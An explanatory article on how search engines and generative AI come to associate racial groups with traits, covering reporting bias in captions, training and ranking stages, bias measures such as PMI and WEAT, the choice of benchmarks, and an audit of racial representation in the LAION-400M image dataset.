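# How search engines and generative AI represent racial groups: training data, ranking and the dispute over remedies

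## How search engines and AI models come to link a group with a trait

Search engines, recommender systems and generative AI models associate racial groups with traits, jobs, places and dangers. A system associates a group with a trait when mentioning either one makes the other more likely to appear in its results. Most of these associations come from text and pictures that people put online for other reasons, and from the procedures companies use to sort that material; engineers seldom write them by hand.

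In a well-known case from around the start of January 2019, someone pointed out to Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, that Google's image search returned only Black couples for "black couples" but interracial couples for "white couples". Sullivan replied that people who post a picture of a white couple tend to call it just a couple, whereas people who post a picture of a mixed couple do mention "white". Google's image search leaned heavily on words, he wrote, and "when we don't get the words, this can happen". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Some Image Search Results Look Racist* (2019) reproduced both result pages and his reply. The next year a search for "white American doctor" brought up Black doctors, and Search Engine Journal's *Why Google Shows Black Doctors in a Search for White Ones* (2020) cited the same explanation. Google still gave it in September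 2025, when its News account wrote that search engines "rely primarily on the text surrounding the image", as PPC Land's *Google admits search engine algorithm challenges amid bias controversy* (2025) reported.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the web holds 1,000 photos of white couples and 50 of mixed couples with one white partner. Captioners write "white" for under 1% of the white couples and 40% of the mixed ones. A search engine that matches words will then find fewer than 10 photos of white couples and 20 of mixed couples. Mixed couples make up more than two thirds of the matches, although they appear in fewer than 5% of the photos. Nobody intended that result, but Google did choose to rely that heavily on text, and there is a separate cause for captioners' tendency to leave whiteness unmentioned.

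### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how common things are in the world and how often people write them down or label them. Gordon and Van Durme's 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* reports that in roughly a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. A program that extracted general facts from text recorded people having eyes nearly a million times, but recorded them having a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the gap partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give only as much information as the listener needs, and partly to people writing about what interests them. Writers are more likely to mention a pencil's colour if it is blue than if it is the usual yellow.

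People describing photographs seem to leave whiteness unmentioned, at least where most people are white. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, searched the captions of COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs described by paid workers. They estimated that the workers named race for 0.03% of the people who appear white and 0.54% of those who appear Black, an eighteenfold difference. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, compared descriptions of 1,014 images in three languages. Dutch and German workers called someone white only to contrast that person with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture; the English descriptions contained five exceptions. Which group goes unmentioned also depends on who is writing. Van Miltenburg and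 colleagues recount an earlier comparison in which English-speaking workers described a woman in a photograph as Asian and Chinese workers described her as middle-aged.

This is good evidence for Sullivan's claim that white people go unlabelled. The evidence is weaker for Sullivan's other claim, that "white" tends to appear when someone of another race is in the picture. In COCO, Zhao and colleagues found that only 26.9% of the mentions of a white person's race came with a mention of someone of another race. Paid workers also wrote these captions about strangers, and people who post their own wedding photos may write differently. But Sullivan's explanation can hold even if that tendency is weak, because if hardly anyone labels white couples, even a modest number of labelled mixed couples will make up much of the results.

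Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that collecting more captions won't fill the gap, because the habits behind the omissions stay the same. They found that words about position, number, time and negation were rare in captions by web authors, paid annotators and language models. Language about position made up an estimated 0.1% of a collection with around two billion captions. Annotators supplied much more of the missing information when instructed to. The researchers did not study race, and they excluded colour words on the ground that models can learn "yellow" from other objects and apply it to bananas. It is not known whether words for race behave more like words for colour or words for number, so extending the argument to racial groups takes some inference.

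### From web page to result

Reporting bias acts at the start of a longer process. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes seven sources of harm across data collection, development and deployment, and an association can enter or grow at almost any point in that process.

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. With each image it can copy the alt text, a short description that a page's author attaches for blind readers and for browsers that fail to load the picture. Software also writes some of these descriptions. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists alt text among the common uses of automatic image tagging, so a crawler may well collect the output of earlier models as well as text written by people. The developer then filters this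 material, removing duplicates, spam, obscene pages and pictures that score poorly on some measure of quality. Every filtering rule changes co-occurrence, which is how often a group and a theme appear together in the remaining data.

Computers compare numbers, so the next step turns each word, caption or picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position in space. Training shifts the positions until items that occur in similar contexts lie close together. CLIP, a model from OpenAI that many later systems build on, puts pictures and text in one space: training pulls each picture towards its own caption and pushes it away from other captions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

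cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it comes to 24/25, or 0.96.

Researchers can then measure an association by taking a first name's average cosine similarity to a list of pleasant words and subtracting its average similarity to a list of unpleasant ones. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes, as a familiar example, embeddings in which names common among African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words than names common among European Americans do. This association comes from the words that appeared around the names in the training text, and no programmer entered it.

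Generative models learn from much the same material, but in a different way. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch to reduce its errors. If a group's name often comes shortly before certain words, the model learns to treat those words as more probable after that name. To build the usual kind of text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written requests, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train the model to remove it, using the captions as a guide. The trained model then starts from pure noise and works towards a picture that fits the request.

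Captions that don't mention race affect image generators differently from search engines. A search for "white couples" will miss a photo of a white couple captioned "couple at the beach", but the photo still trains an image generator on what "couple" looks like. If most such photos show white people, the generator will show white people by default when the user doesn't name a group.

After pretraining, developers adjust the model towards outputs that people prefer, a stage called post-training. They often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences and score outputs automatically. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of image generators use these scores to filter training pictures, tune the generator, adjust the noise from which a picture starts, and pick the best of several finished pictures. One reward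 model, PickScore, was trained on choices made by anonymous visitors to a web application, who selected the image they preferred. Its scores therefore reflect those visitors' preferences about faces as well as about lighting and composition. Because developers can use the same score at several stages, the same preference can affect a picture more than once.

Finally, the system produces output for the user. A search engine uses evidence such as matching words, cosine similarity and past clicks to give each candidate a relevance score, a number that estimates how well it fits the query, and sorts the candidates by score. A recommender works without a query, predicting from a person's earlier behaviour what that person will watch, read or buy next. In both, an item's position governs how much attention it gets, and the resulting clicks can shape later scores. A generative model chooses its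 output using probabilities. If it gives a trait a probability of 60%, it will mention the trait in about 60% of its answers when it samples straight from its probabilities, and in every answer when the developer has set it to always choose the most likely option. The second setting produces amplification, meaning that the output is more skewed than the data. Search-grounded answers, which a language model writes from newly retrieved pages, can take on associations from both the ranking and the model.

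### What "racial group" means in this work

None of these stages requires the system to know anyone's race, which is hard to measure. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, treat race as a social category that history and politics have shaped and that has real effects on people's lives. They distinguish between how people describe their race in their own words, which box they tick on a form, how they believe others see them, and how they look to a stranger. These can differ for the same person. In 1960 the United States census moved from interviewers' judgments to self-identification, which changed what its race figures measured. Hanna and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the research question. How people identify suits research on voting or attitudes, while observed race suits research on discrimination, since people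 discriminate on what they perceive.

Auditors, who test a system from outside by sending it controlled inputs and measuring the outputs, usually have only perceived race to work with. In text they rely on names, dialect or an explicit label. In pictures they rely on appearance, and generated people cannot be asked how they identify. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), researchers asked raters for their first impression of synthetic faces, offering six racial categories and an "other" button. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) uses seven categories of perceived race and notes that no objectively valid set exists. Relying on perception limits studies of depiction less than it might seem to, because the ordinary viewer of a search page or a generated image also has only perception to go on.

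Some auditors prefer to measure skin tone. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) used racial terms in its prompts but scored only the skin tone of the people generated, on the grounds that nobody can reliably infer race from appearance alone. But skin tone and race don't correspond one to one, so a finding about darker skin isn't automatically a finding about Black people.

The choice of skin tone scale matters as well. Dermatologists devised the Fitzpatrick scale to predict how skin responds to ultraviolet light. It began with four types and later gained two darker ones, and critics say it favours light skin. The Monk Skin Tone scale, by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) judged ten a workable middle between Fitzpatrick's six and an older chart's 36, which raters may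 not be able to tell apart. They had five professional photographers in India and five in the United States use the Monk scale. Each panel was fairly consistent, but the two differed significantly on three images, with the Indian photographers tending towards lighter shades. Ten people can't establish much about two countries, but larger groups of trained raters also differed systematically by region. Schumann and colleagues advise drawing raters from several places and collecting more ratings per image. When Google released the Monk scale in 2022, it planned to use it to detect and rank images so that broad searches would show a wider range of people. It also said that how people label content online remained a key factor in the results.

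### Harm by depiction and harm by denial

Most of this literature uses a distinction between allocational and representational harm that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others introduced. In the wording of Blodgett and colleagues, allocational (often "allocative") harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities such as credit or jobs unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. A hiring program that rejects qualified Black applicants causes allocational harm, while search engines and image generators mostly risk representational harm.

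Researchers often justify studying how groups are depicted by saying that depictions may affect how opportunities are allocated. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, while only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Many speculated that a model's stereotypes would affect later uses such as résumé filtering. Blodgett and colleagues prefer to treat representational harm as a harm in its own right. On Katzman and colleagues' account, it damages a group's standing in society and so harms all its members, including those who never saw the offending result.

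Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate what a system does from the effect it has. They class stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as behaviours, and the resulting entrenchment of a social hierarchy as the harm. On their account, this harm occurs as soon as the system produces the output. Changes in what people believe may follow at once, later or not at all. Stereotyping includes flattering generalisations, such as the picture of Asian Americans as a "model minority". A sceptic could object that, under this definition, no finding about viewers could show that an output of the relevant kind was harmless. The distinction is still useful to a sceptic, because an auditor can measure behaviour by counting outputs but needs an experiment with viewers to measure beliefs.

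Although the "white couples" results denied nobody a job or a loan, they arguably did representational harm, because they belong to a pattern that treats white couples as the default and Black couples as a special kind. Google replied that search engines reflect how people label things on the web. This explains where the link came from, but not how it affects the people who see it.

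## What counts as a biased picture of a racial group

Suppose an image generator shows each racial group in proportion to its share of the United States census, but shows every Black person as an athlete. An auditor would need to count race and occupation together to find the problem. Counting race alone would miss it, and so might checking each picture separately, since a picture of a Black athlete is neither false nor insulting.

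People who call a system's output biased may mean that it shows too few or too many members of a group, links the group with a trait, treats one group as the default, makes a group's members look alike, or demeans them. A hypothetical generator could show the right number of people from each group and still link groups with traits in about as skewed a way as possible.

### The five faults

The easiest kind of bias to check is how often each group appears. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) compared the names of characters in stories by language models, including ChatGPT 3.5, with the US population. Names typical of white Americans appeared as much as 34% more often than expected from population shares, and names typical of other groups appeared 33% to 78% less often. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists both overrepresentation and underrepresentation as representational harms.

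A skewed association concerns what a group appears with. It can exist at any headcount, as the athletes show.

A default is harder to spot because it concerns what a system does when nobody mentions a group. It can appear even in pictures without people. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) describes a test of five image generators on cars, laptops, teddy bears and five other kinds of object. The requests first named no group, then an age group, a gender or an ethnicity. The pictures from requests that named no group differed least from those for middle-aged people (a divergence score of 0.222) and white people (0.234), and most from those for elderly people (0.302).

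Homogenisation means portraying the members of a group with too little variety. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote stories about people from different groups in response to otherwise identical prompts. The stories about Chinese people mentioned kung fu, and those about Latina women repeatedly used words like "passionate" and "vibrant". These stories were both homogenised and stereotyped, but a generator could also homogenise a group without using a familiar stereotype, for example by giving every member the same pose, age and smile.

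For pictures, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, measure this with a "homogeneity gap":

gap = average similarity between pictures of the same group − average similarity between those pictures and pictures of other groups

where similarity is the cosine similarity of the embeddings. Some gap is to be expected, because people of one group may share physical features, so the useful comparison is between the gaps of different groups. In all three generators that Mucher and colleagues tested, the pictures their classifier labelled Black resembled each other more than those of any other racial category did.

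A single output can be enough to show demeaning content, whereas the other four faults usually take many outputs to detect. In the best-known case, Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". Katzman and colleagues point out that neither the tag nor the picture would have been a problem alone, but the pairing is demeaning because of a long history of likening Black people to apes. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) similarly argues that a disparaging remark in text can hurt someone immediately, whereas stereotyping and erasure become clearer across a whole distribution.

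### How taxonomies of harm divide the ground

Researchers have proposed several taxonomies of representational harm, but their categories don't match these faults neatly. For image tagging, Katzman and colleagues list four harms: stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it, and reifying it, which means treating a social category as natural and fixed. They add that tagging people by race or gender denies them the chance to identify themselves, which harms them as individuals and can lead to the other four harms.

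Showing too few members of a group is a fairly clear case of erasure, and a skewed association often amounts to stereotyping. Homogenisation is harder to classify. Corvi and colleagues count it as erasure, which they define as presenting a social hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is. But their definition of stereotyping also involves presenting a group's members as similar to one another, so a set of near-identical pictures could arguably count as either. Unlike Katzman and colleagues, they treat reification as a consequence of the other behaviours rather than a separate one.

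A more serious difficulty is that Corvi and colleagues classify individual statements, such as "All [group] are [characteristic]", and acknowledge that their framework would need some adaptation to cover other approaches. Each picture from the athlete generator is unobjectionable, and none is equivalent to such a statement, because the generalisation appears only across the series.

Nor does the choice of measuring method reveal which harm an auditor is after. Katzman and colleagues sort the methods into five kinds and show that each can detect every one of their four harms. To look for demeaning treatment by race, for example, an auditor could:

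- check whether a tagger's vocabulary includes racial slurs
- compare how often it applies "beautiful" to white people and to others
- compare how accurately it applies "human" to each group
- edit a cheongsam, a Chinese dress, into a photo and see whether the tag "costume" appears
- examine which parts of the picture influenced the tag, in case the tagger relied on a person of colour's facial features when it chose "janitor".

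Reducing one harm can also increase another. If a tagger describes Black and white football players differently, a developer can remove the stereotype by forcing the two sets of tags to match. Katzman and colleagues observe that this may cause erasure by hiding how race affects the players' lives. They think the tagger's intended use can settle some of these conflicts. A social media platform might reasonably drop a risky tag, while a service that describes pictures to blind users might decide that leaving people out is worse than the occasional wrong tag.

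### Measuring an association

Take 10,000 captioned pictures of people, of which 1,000 show members of group B. Among the 200 pictures with a crime word in the caption, 30 show group B. Its share is therefore 10% overall and 15% among the crime captions. The relative change is

relative change = (share with the theme − overall share) / overall share = (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10 = +50%

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* applies this measure to crime words in a real collection of web images and reports a figure of +51% for people perceived as Black.

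Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(B, crime) = ln [ P(B and crime) / (P(B) × P(crime)) ]

Here P(B and crime) is 30/10,000, or 0.003. If the two were unrelated, it would be 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so PMI is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative value means the two occur together less often than they would by chance. Relative change and PMI carry the same information in this case because PMI is the natural logarithm of one plus the relative change. For the athlete generator, suppose that 130 of 1,000 pictures show Black people, and that all 130 are among the 200 pictures that show athletes. The Black share rises from 13% overall to 65% among athletes, a relative change of +400% and a PMI of 1.61.

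Such figures are easy to overinterpret. In the crime example, 97% of group B's pictures have no crime word in the caption, and 85% of the pictures with a crime word show people outside group B. The person shown in a picture with a crime word may also be a police officer or a victim. Small samples can mislead too, since 3 pictures out of 20 would give the same +50%, but chance alone would often produce that result. The largest possible relative increase depends on a group's share of all the pictures. It is 100% for a group with half of them and 9,900% for a group with 1%, so comparing a majority with a small minority on this scale takes care.

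These measures need countable items. For embeddings, researchers use the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled on a psychological test. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, and psychologists take faster sorting as a sign that two ideas are linked in the person's mind. WEAT replaces speed with cosine similarity. It starts from two equal lists of names, X and Y. Each name gets a score s, its average similarity to pleasant words minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones, and the effect size is

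d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

The largest possible value is 2. To test whether chance could explain the result, researchers split the names into two equal lists in every possible way and calculate the proportion of splits that give a bigger difference.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran WEAT on embeddings built from 840 billion words and other tokens of web text. The gap in favour of European American names over African American ones had an effect size of 1.41, nearly as large as the 1.50 for flowers over insects. In the original psychological study of race, the effect size was 1.17 among 26 people, but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly because the human test measures variation among people, while WEAT measures variation among words.

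The effect size also measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how far apart they are. If two names in X score 0.08 and 0.06, and two in Y score 0.02 and 0.00, d is about 1.9. Dividing every score by ten leaves d unchanged, though the similarities now hardly differ. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) explains that the test can confirm a particular stereotype, but a null result can't establish that there is none.

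### Choosing a benchmark

All these measures define skew relative to a benchmark. If a search for "lawyer" returns 100 pictures and 8 of them show Black lawyers, whether 8 is too few depends on the benchmark used.

| Benchmark | Black lawyers expected in 100 pictures | Result for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for four groups | 25 | Far too few |
| US population | About 13 | Too few |
| US lawyers | 5 | Slightly too many |
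| The web's own content (supposing 3% of its lawyer pictures show Black people) | 3 | Too many |
| The user's intent (supposing a user in Lagos wants local lawyers) | Nearly 100 | Far too few |

A benchmark of equal shares depends on how many groups the auditor chooses to recognise. With seven categories instead of four, each group's expected share falls from 25% to about 14%. If the benchmark is population shares, the auditor has to choose a population. Mucher and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo strayed furthest from US census figures, partly because it showed many Asian people, but they note that its output would be closer to a worldwide benchmark. The US Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and Mucher and colleagues think a public body might be compelling speech if it required AI companies to meet demographic targets. They therefore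 report the gap from the census without recommending that anyone close it.

Occupational shares show who does a job now, including the effects of any past exclusion. They also don't cover requests that name no occupation. No agency publishes racial shares for a request like "a happy person", so the system described in *Who Defines Fairness?* falls back on equal shares of six skin types. The web's own content is the right benchmark for detecting amplification, but a system can pass that test while accurately copying a very lopsided web.

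*Who Defines Fairness?* proposes using the user's intent as the standard, by letting users declare a target and then measuring how closely the pictures match it. This makes the choice of target visible, but the paper concedes that a user may pick a biased one.

Once there is a benchmark, an auditor needs a way to sum up the distance from it. Mucher and colleagues use total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × the sum over all groups of |share in the output − share in the benchmark|

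One measure compares each group's share of a model's pictures with its share of a reference population. It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Measured against the census, Stable Diffusion averaged 0.452, while Flux Schnell scored 0.310 and Google's Imagen 4 Fast 0.312. Yet Stable Diffusion also produced the most varied skin tones of the three, so an auditor interested in skin tone might well rank it first. A set of pictures can also score well on each attribute separately but lack a combination of them. For example, it may be half women and 13% Black and contain no Black women. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) addresses this by reporting the worst deviation among many intersecting groups.

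### The argument that the system only mirrors the world

Google's answer to the "white couples" complaint, that search engines reflect how people label the web, is close to a more general defence:

1. The data reflect the world.
2. The system reflects the data.
3. An accurate reflection is not a wrong.

If all three premises hold, there is nothing wrong with a system that shows a racial group in an unflattering light, and complaints should be directed at society. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) discusses a distinction from Mitchell and colleagues that helps separate the premises. Statistical bias is a gap between the world and the data, and societal bias is a gap between the world as it should be and the world as it is. Anyone who says the data reflect the world is denying statistical bias, while the claim that accurate reflections are harmless is about societal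 bias.

There is some good evidence that training data reflect the world. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how closely their embeddings associated the words for 50 occupations with women and the percentage of women in each job. They call such associations "veridical", meaning true to the facts. But this result concerns gender, and a correlation doesn't show that the associations match the real gaps in size. Embeddings that exaggerated every gap in the same proportion would correlate just as well. Captions also tend to leave whiteness unmentioned, so they misstate how common it is.

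The result for names is more awkward for the mirror theorist, because it is hard to say what fact about the world could make European American names more "pleasant". The mirror theorist can correctly reply that people's attitudes are part of the world and that text records them. The published version of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, describes text as containing "accurate imprints of our historic biases". But this reply weakens the mirror theorist's position, because an accurate record of what writers feel about a group is not an accurate picture of the group. People looking at search results or generated images will usually assume they are seeing an accurate picture of the group.

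**The system reflects the data.** In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, simple counts of which words appeared with which gender predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in the models tested, but the results for race were inconclusive. The data therefore matter a great deal, though direct co-occurrence leaves a substantial part of the variation unexplained. Even perfect prediction would not rule out amplification, because a model that doubled every skew in its data would still be perfectly predictable.

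*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that bias can enter through the design of an algorithm and the building of a model as well as through the data. Setting a model to give its most likely answer amplifies whatever skew the data contain, even if the engineer chose that setting for reliability. The mirror theorist can answer that such choices have nothing to do with race, which may well excuse the engineer but doesn't rescue the premise. A better reply is that these are errors of accuracy, which developers should correct, and that the mirror theorist's argument applies to the corrected system. A mirror theorist who gives this reply should welcome audits that compare outputs with the data and with the world.

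Some critics argue that an image generator can do harm even after developers correct its errors and it reflects society accurately. Only 5% of US lawyers are Black, so a generator that matches the profession will show a Black lawyer about once in 20 pictures. Mucher and colleagues imagine a schoolgirl who asks for a lawyer six times, sees six white men and concludes that lawyers don't look like her. At 5%, a set of six pictures would include no Black lawyer nearly three-quarters of the time. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) makes the general objection that an algorithm can reinforce an injustice by reproducing it accurately.

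Mirror theorists have two replies. First, a corrected picture can conceal the injustice. Someone who searches for pictures of a parliament may want to know who sits in it, and a page that shows equal numbers of every group would hide the exclusion that critics want people to notice. Second, somebody has to decide what the world should look like, and a company with a billion users is not an obvious authority on that. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* acknowledges that this decision requires a philosophical position and can't be derived from the data.

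But leaving the data alone is also a decision. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that the choice of baseline depends on the model's purpose. A model that predicts a bank's decisions should reproduce even the biased ones, but a model that advises the bank perhaps should not. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who take a related view, use "bias" for any prior information, without which no system could learn, and "prejudice" for bias with harmful consequences. They argue that because only the consequences distinguish the two, no algorithm can remove prejudice by itself, and people have to act on what they know about their society.

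The mirror argument is therefore strongest when a user asks a factual question and the system has an accurate source. It is much weaker when a user asks only for "a lawyer", because it is unclear whether they want the profession shown as it is. It is weaker still for the athlete generator, which gets the headcounts right but badly misrepresents what Black people do.

### When groups should be treated differently

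In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that treating every group identically, though an obvious way to avoid skewed associations, is often a mistake. They mention that Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis in 2024 and, in another case, suggested the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. They use "difference awareness" to mean a model's ability to treat groups differently when it should.

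Wang and colleagues divide tests of fairness into three kinds. Descriptive tests have factual answers, such as which religious groups could claim asylum from a given country. Normative tests depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Correlation tests, such as completing "The woman worked as", leave open whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be. They examined 37 published collections of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded ignoring group differences, and more than half were correlation tests.

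Their own collection has eight parts, each with 1,000 questions where the groups differ in a relevant way and 1,000 where they don't. One question asks whether a shop with a ban on headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so the right answer is the cap. Wang and colleagues score the answers in two ways:

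DiffAware = correct choices of group / all questions where the groups differ

CtxtAware = correct choices of group / (correct choices of group + cases where the model singled out a group and should have treated both alike)

The second score, CtxtAware, penalises a model for picking a group when there is no difference between groups. A model that always does this, but always picks the right group when there is a difference, gets 1 for DiffAware and only 0.5 for CtxtAware.

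In late 2024 Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Two, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Telling models to be unbiased generally lowered their DiffAware scores, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

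The normative questions arguably assume contested answers. One part assumes that employers should make extra efforts to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, which many people reject. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise them to choose the parts that suit their purpose. The factual questions are less open to this objection. The scores also combine race with gender, religion and other categories, so they don't show how well models handle race in particular.

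Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer a different explanation for the low scores. They suspect that models can often recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment as an easier rule. They therefore had models decide whether the situation called for different treatment before answering the question. On the four normative parts, across ten models that included the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, this two-step method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 comparisons. A higher DiffAware score could also mean only that a model has become readier to single groups out, as Wang and colleagues saw when they prompted models to pay more attention to differences. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct answer to the first step, some models' final decisions got no better, or got worse.

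## What web-scale training data say about racial groups

Web data can misrepresent a racial group by including too little material by or about the group, or by portraying it in a narrow or hostile way. Gathering more of the same material eases the shortage but doesn't correct the skewed portrayal. For years researchers had to mostly guess at the racial makeup of the largest image collections, because these come with no record of who appears in them.

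### Who appears in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public list of links to about 400 million web pictures, each with its alt text. LAION, a German nonprofit, built it from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Developers have trained open versions of CLIP on it and Stable Diffusion on parts of a larger successor, LAION-5B. Earlier audits examined only samples or only the text. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, researchers aimed to label every visible person. Some links had stopped working, so they used the 376 million pictures, about nine tenths of the original, that they could still download in September 2022.

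A detection program drew boxes around about 277 million people. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million pictures. One person checked 200 pictures and found that the boxes were right in 82.5% of them. In 10% the program had boxed something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed somebody.

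Labelling perceived race took longer. For each of seven groups, the researchers listed country names and other terms, some of them derogatory, and took a million boxes from pictures whose captions contained one. Three multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, then labelled each box. The researchers kept a box only if all three labels matched the caption. This left 33.5% of the boxes in the Black category but only 2.7% in the Latino category. They gathered 25,000 of these boxes per group, plus 25,000 that all three models had labelled unclear. They trained a classifier on four fifths of them and ran it on the whole collection. The classifier was therefore trained on the people whose perceived race was easiest for other models to label, so it may do worse on people who look less typical.

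It matched 87% of the labels in a test set that the researchers had put aside. They also asked two people to label 648 pictures, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.64 between the classifier and the human annotators, and 0.65 between the two annotators. If all eight labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and a kappa of 0.65 would mean the two annotators agreed on about 69% of the pictures.

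The classifier's labels match people's judgments about as well as those judgments match each other, but people disagree about perceived race in many pictures. Much of the disagreement involved White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, or East Asian and Southeast Asian people. Agreement would probably be lower on a random sample, because the researchers chose the 648 pictures to cover the labels the classifier had already assigned.

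The classifier labelled about 28% of people as white, 7% as Black and more than half as unclear, so white people made up over half of those it placed in any group. Their true share may be higher, since in the test set the classifier labelled white people unclear more often than it did members of other groups. But its scores for "Black" and "unclear" also tended to rise together across the collection, so it may have labelled some Black people unclear too. CC12M, a separate collection of 12 million web pictures, had a similar make-up, with a somewhat higher share of white people.

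Among the pictures in LAION-400M that show people, 603,457 have captions naming the United States, 601,939 India and 469,266 France. India has about 20 times as many people as France but only 28% more pictures. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia are also underrepresented relative to their populations, partly because the dataset's captions are mostly in English.

### What goes with each group

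The researchers searched the alt text for 63 words connected with crime, such as "thief", "arrest" and "terrorist". People perceived as Middle Eastern made up roughly three times as large a share of the pictures with these words as of all pictures (+206%). Black people's share was 51% larger, while the shares of white and East Asian people were each 22% smaller. Pictures of Middle Eastern people were therefore about four times as likely as pictures of white people to have a crime word in their alt text (3.06 / 0.78), and pictures of Black people were about twice as likely (1.51 / 0.78).

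Some of these matches have nothing to do with crime, because the list includes words with other meanings, such as "battery", which can be part of a phone, and "assault", which can describe a type of rifle. Matches for phone batteries are probably spread evenly across the groups, but matches for rifles may not be. They could inflate the Middle Eastern figure, because many of those pictures show soldiers and weapons. Such errors seem unlikely to account for a fourfold gap.

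Captions for Middle Eastern people were also the most negative. The researchers used a program that scores text from −1 to 1 by looking up positive and negative words. With neutral captions excluded, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, and the average score was 0.03, compared with about 0.11 for white and Southeast Asian people. A news caption about a bombing would score badly even if it contained nothing hostile to the people pictured, so the scores reflect how often a group appears alongside negative subjects more than open hostility toward it.

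The researchers also had a multimodal model describe each person from the picture, which helps show whether the link with crime comes from the pictures or from what people wrote beside them. Crime words appeared in only 0.1–0.3% of these descriptions, but still twice as often for Middle Eastern people as for white people. Average sentiment was about the same for Black and white people. The link between Middle Eastern people and crime therefore seems to come partly from the pictures, through scenes of armed conflict, and partly from the human captions. The exact division is uncertain, because the model's developers had trained it to avoid offensive language, and it may have its own biases.

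The researchers then used these descriptions to find the themes most closely tied to each group. They turned each description into an embedding and trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break an embedding into a few recurring features. They matched the features to 2,392 topic names, calculated the PMI between each group and each topic, and averaged the results over 24 autoencoders. They then condensed the top 20 topics for each group by hand. The table gives some of the themes.

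| Perceived group | Themes for men | Themes for women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Basketball, American football, assault and injury | Gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
| East Asian | Anime and comics, video games, martial arts | Anime and comics, Chinese culture, school and languages |
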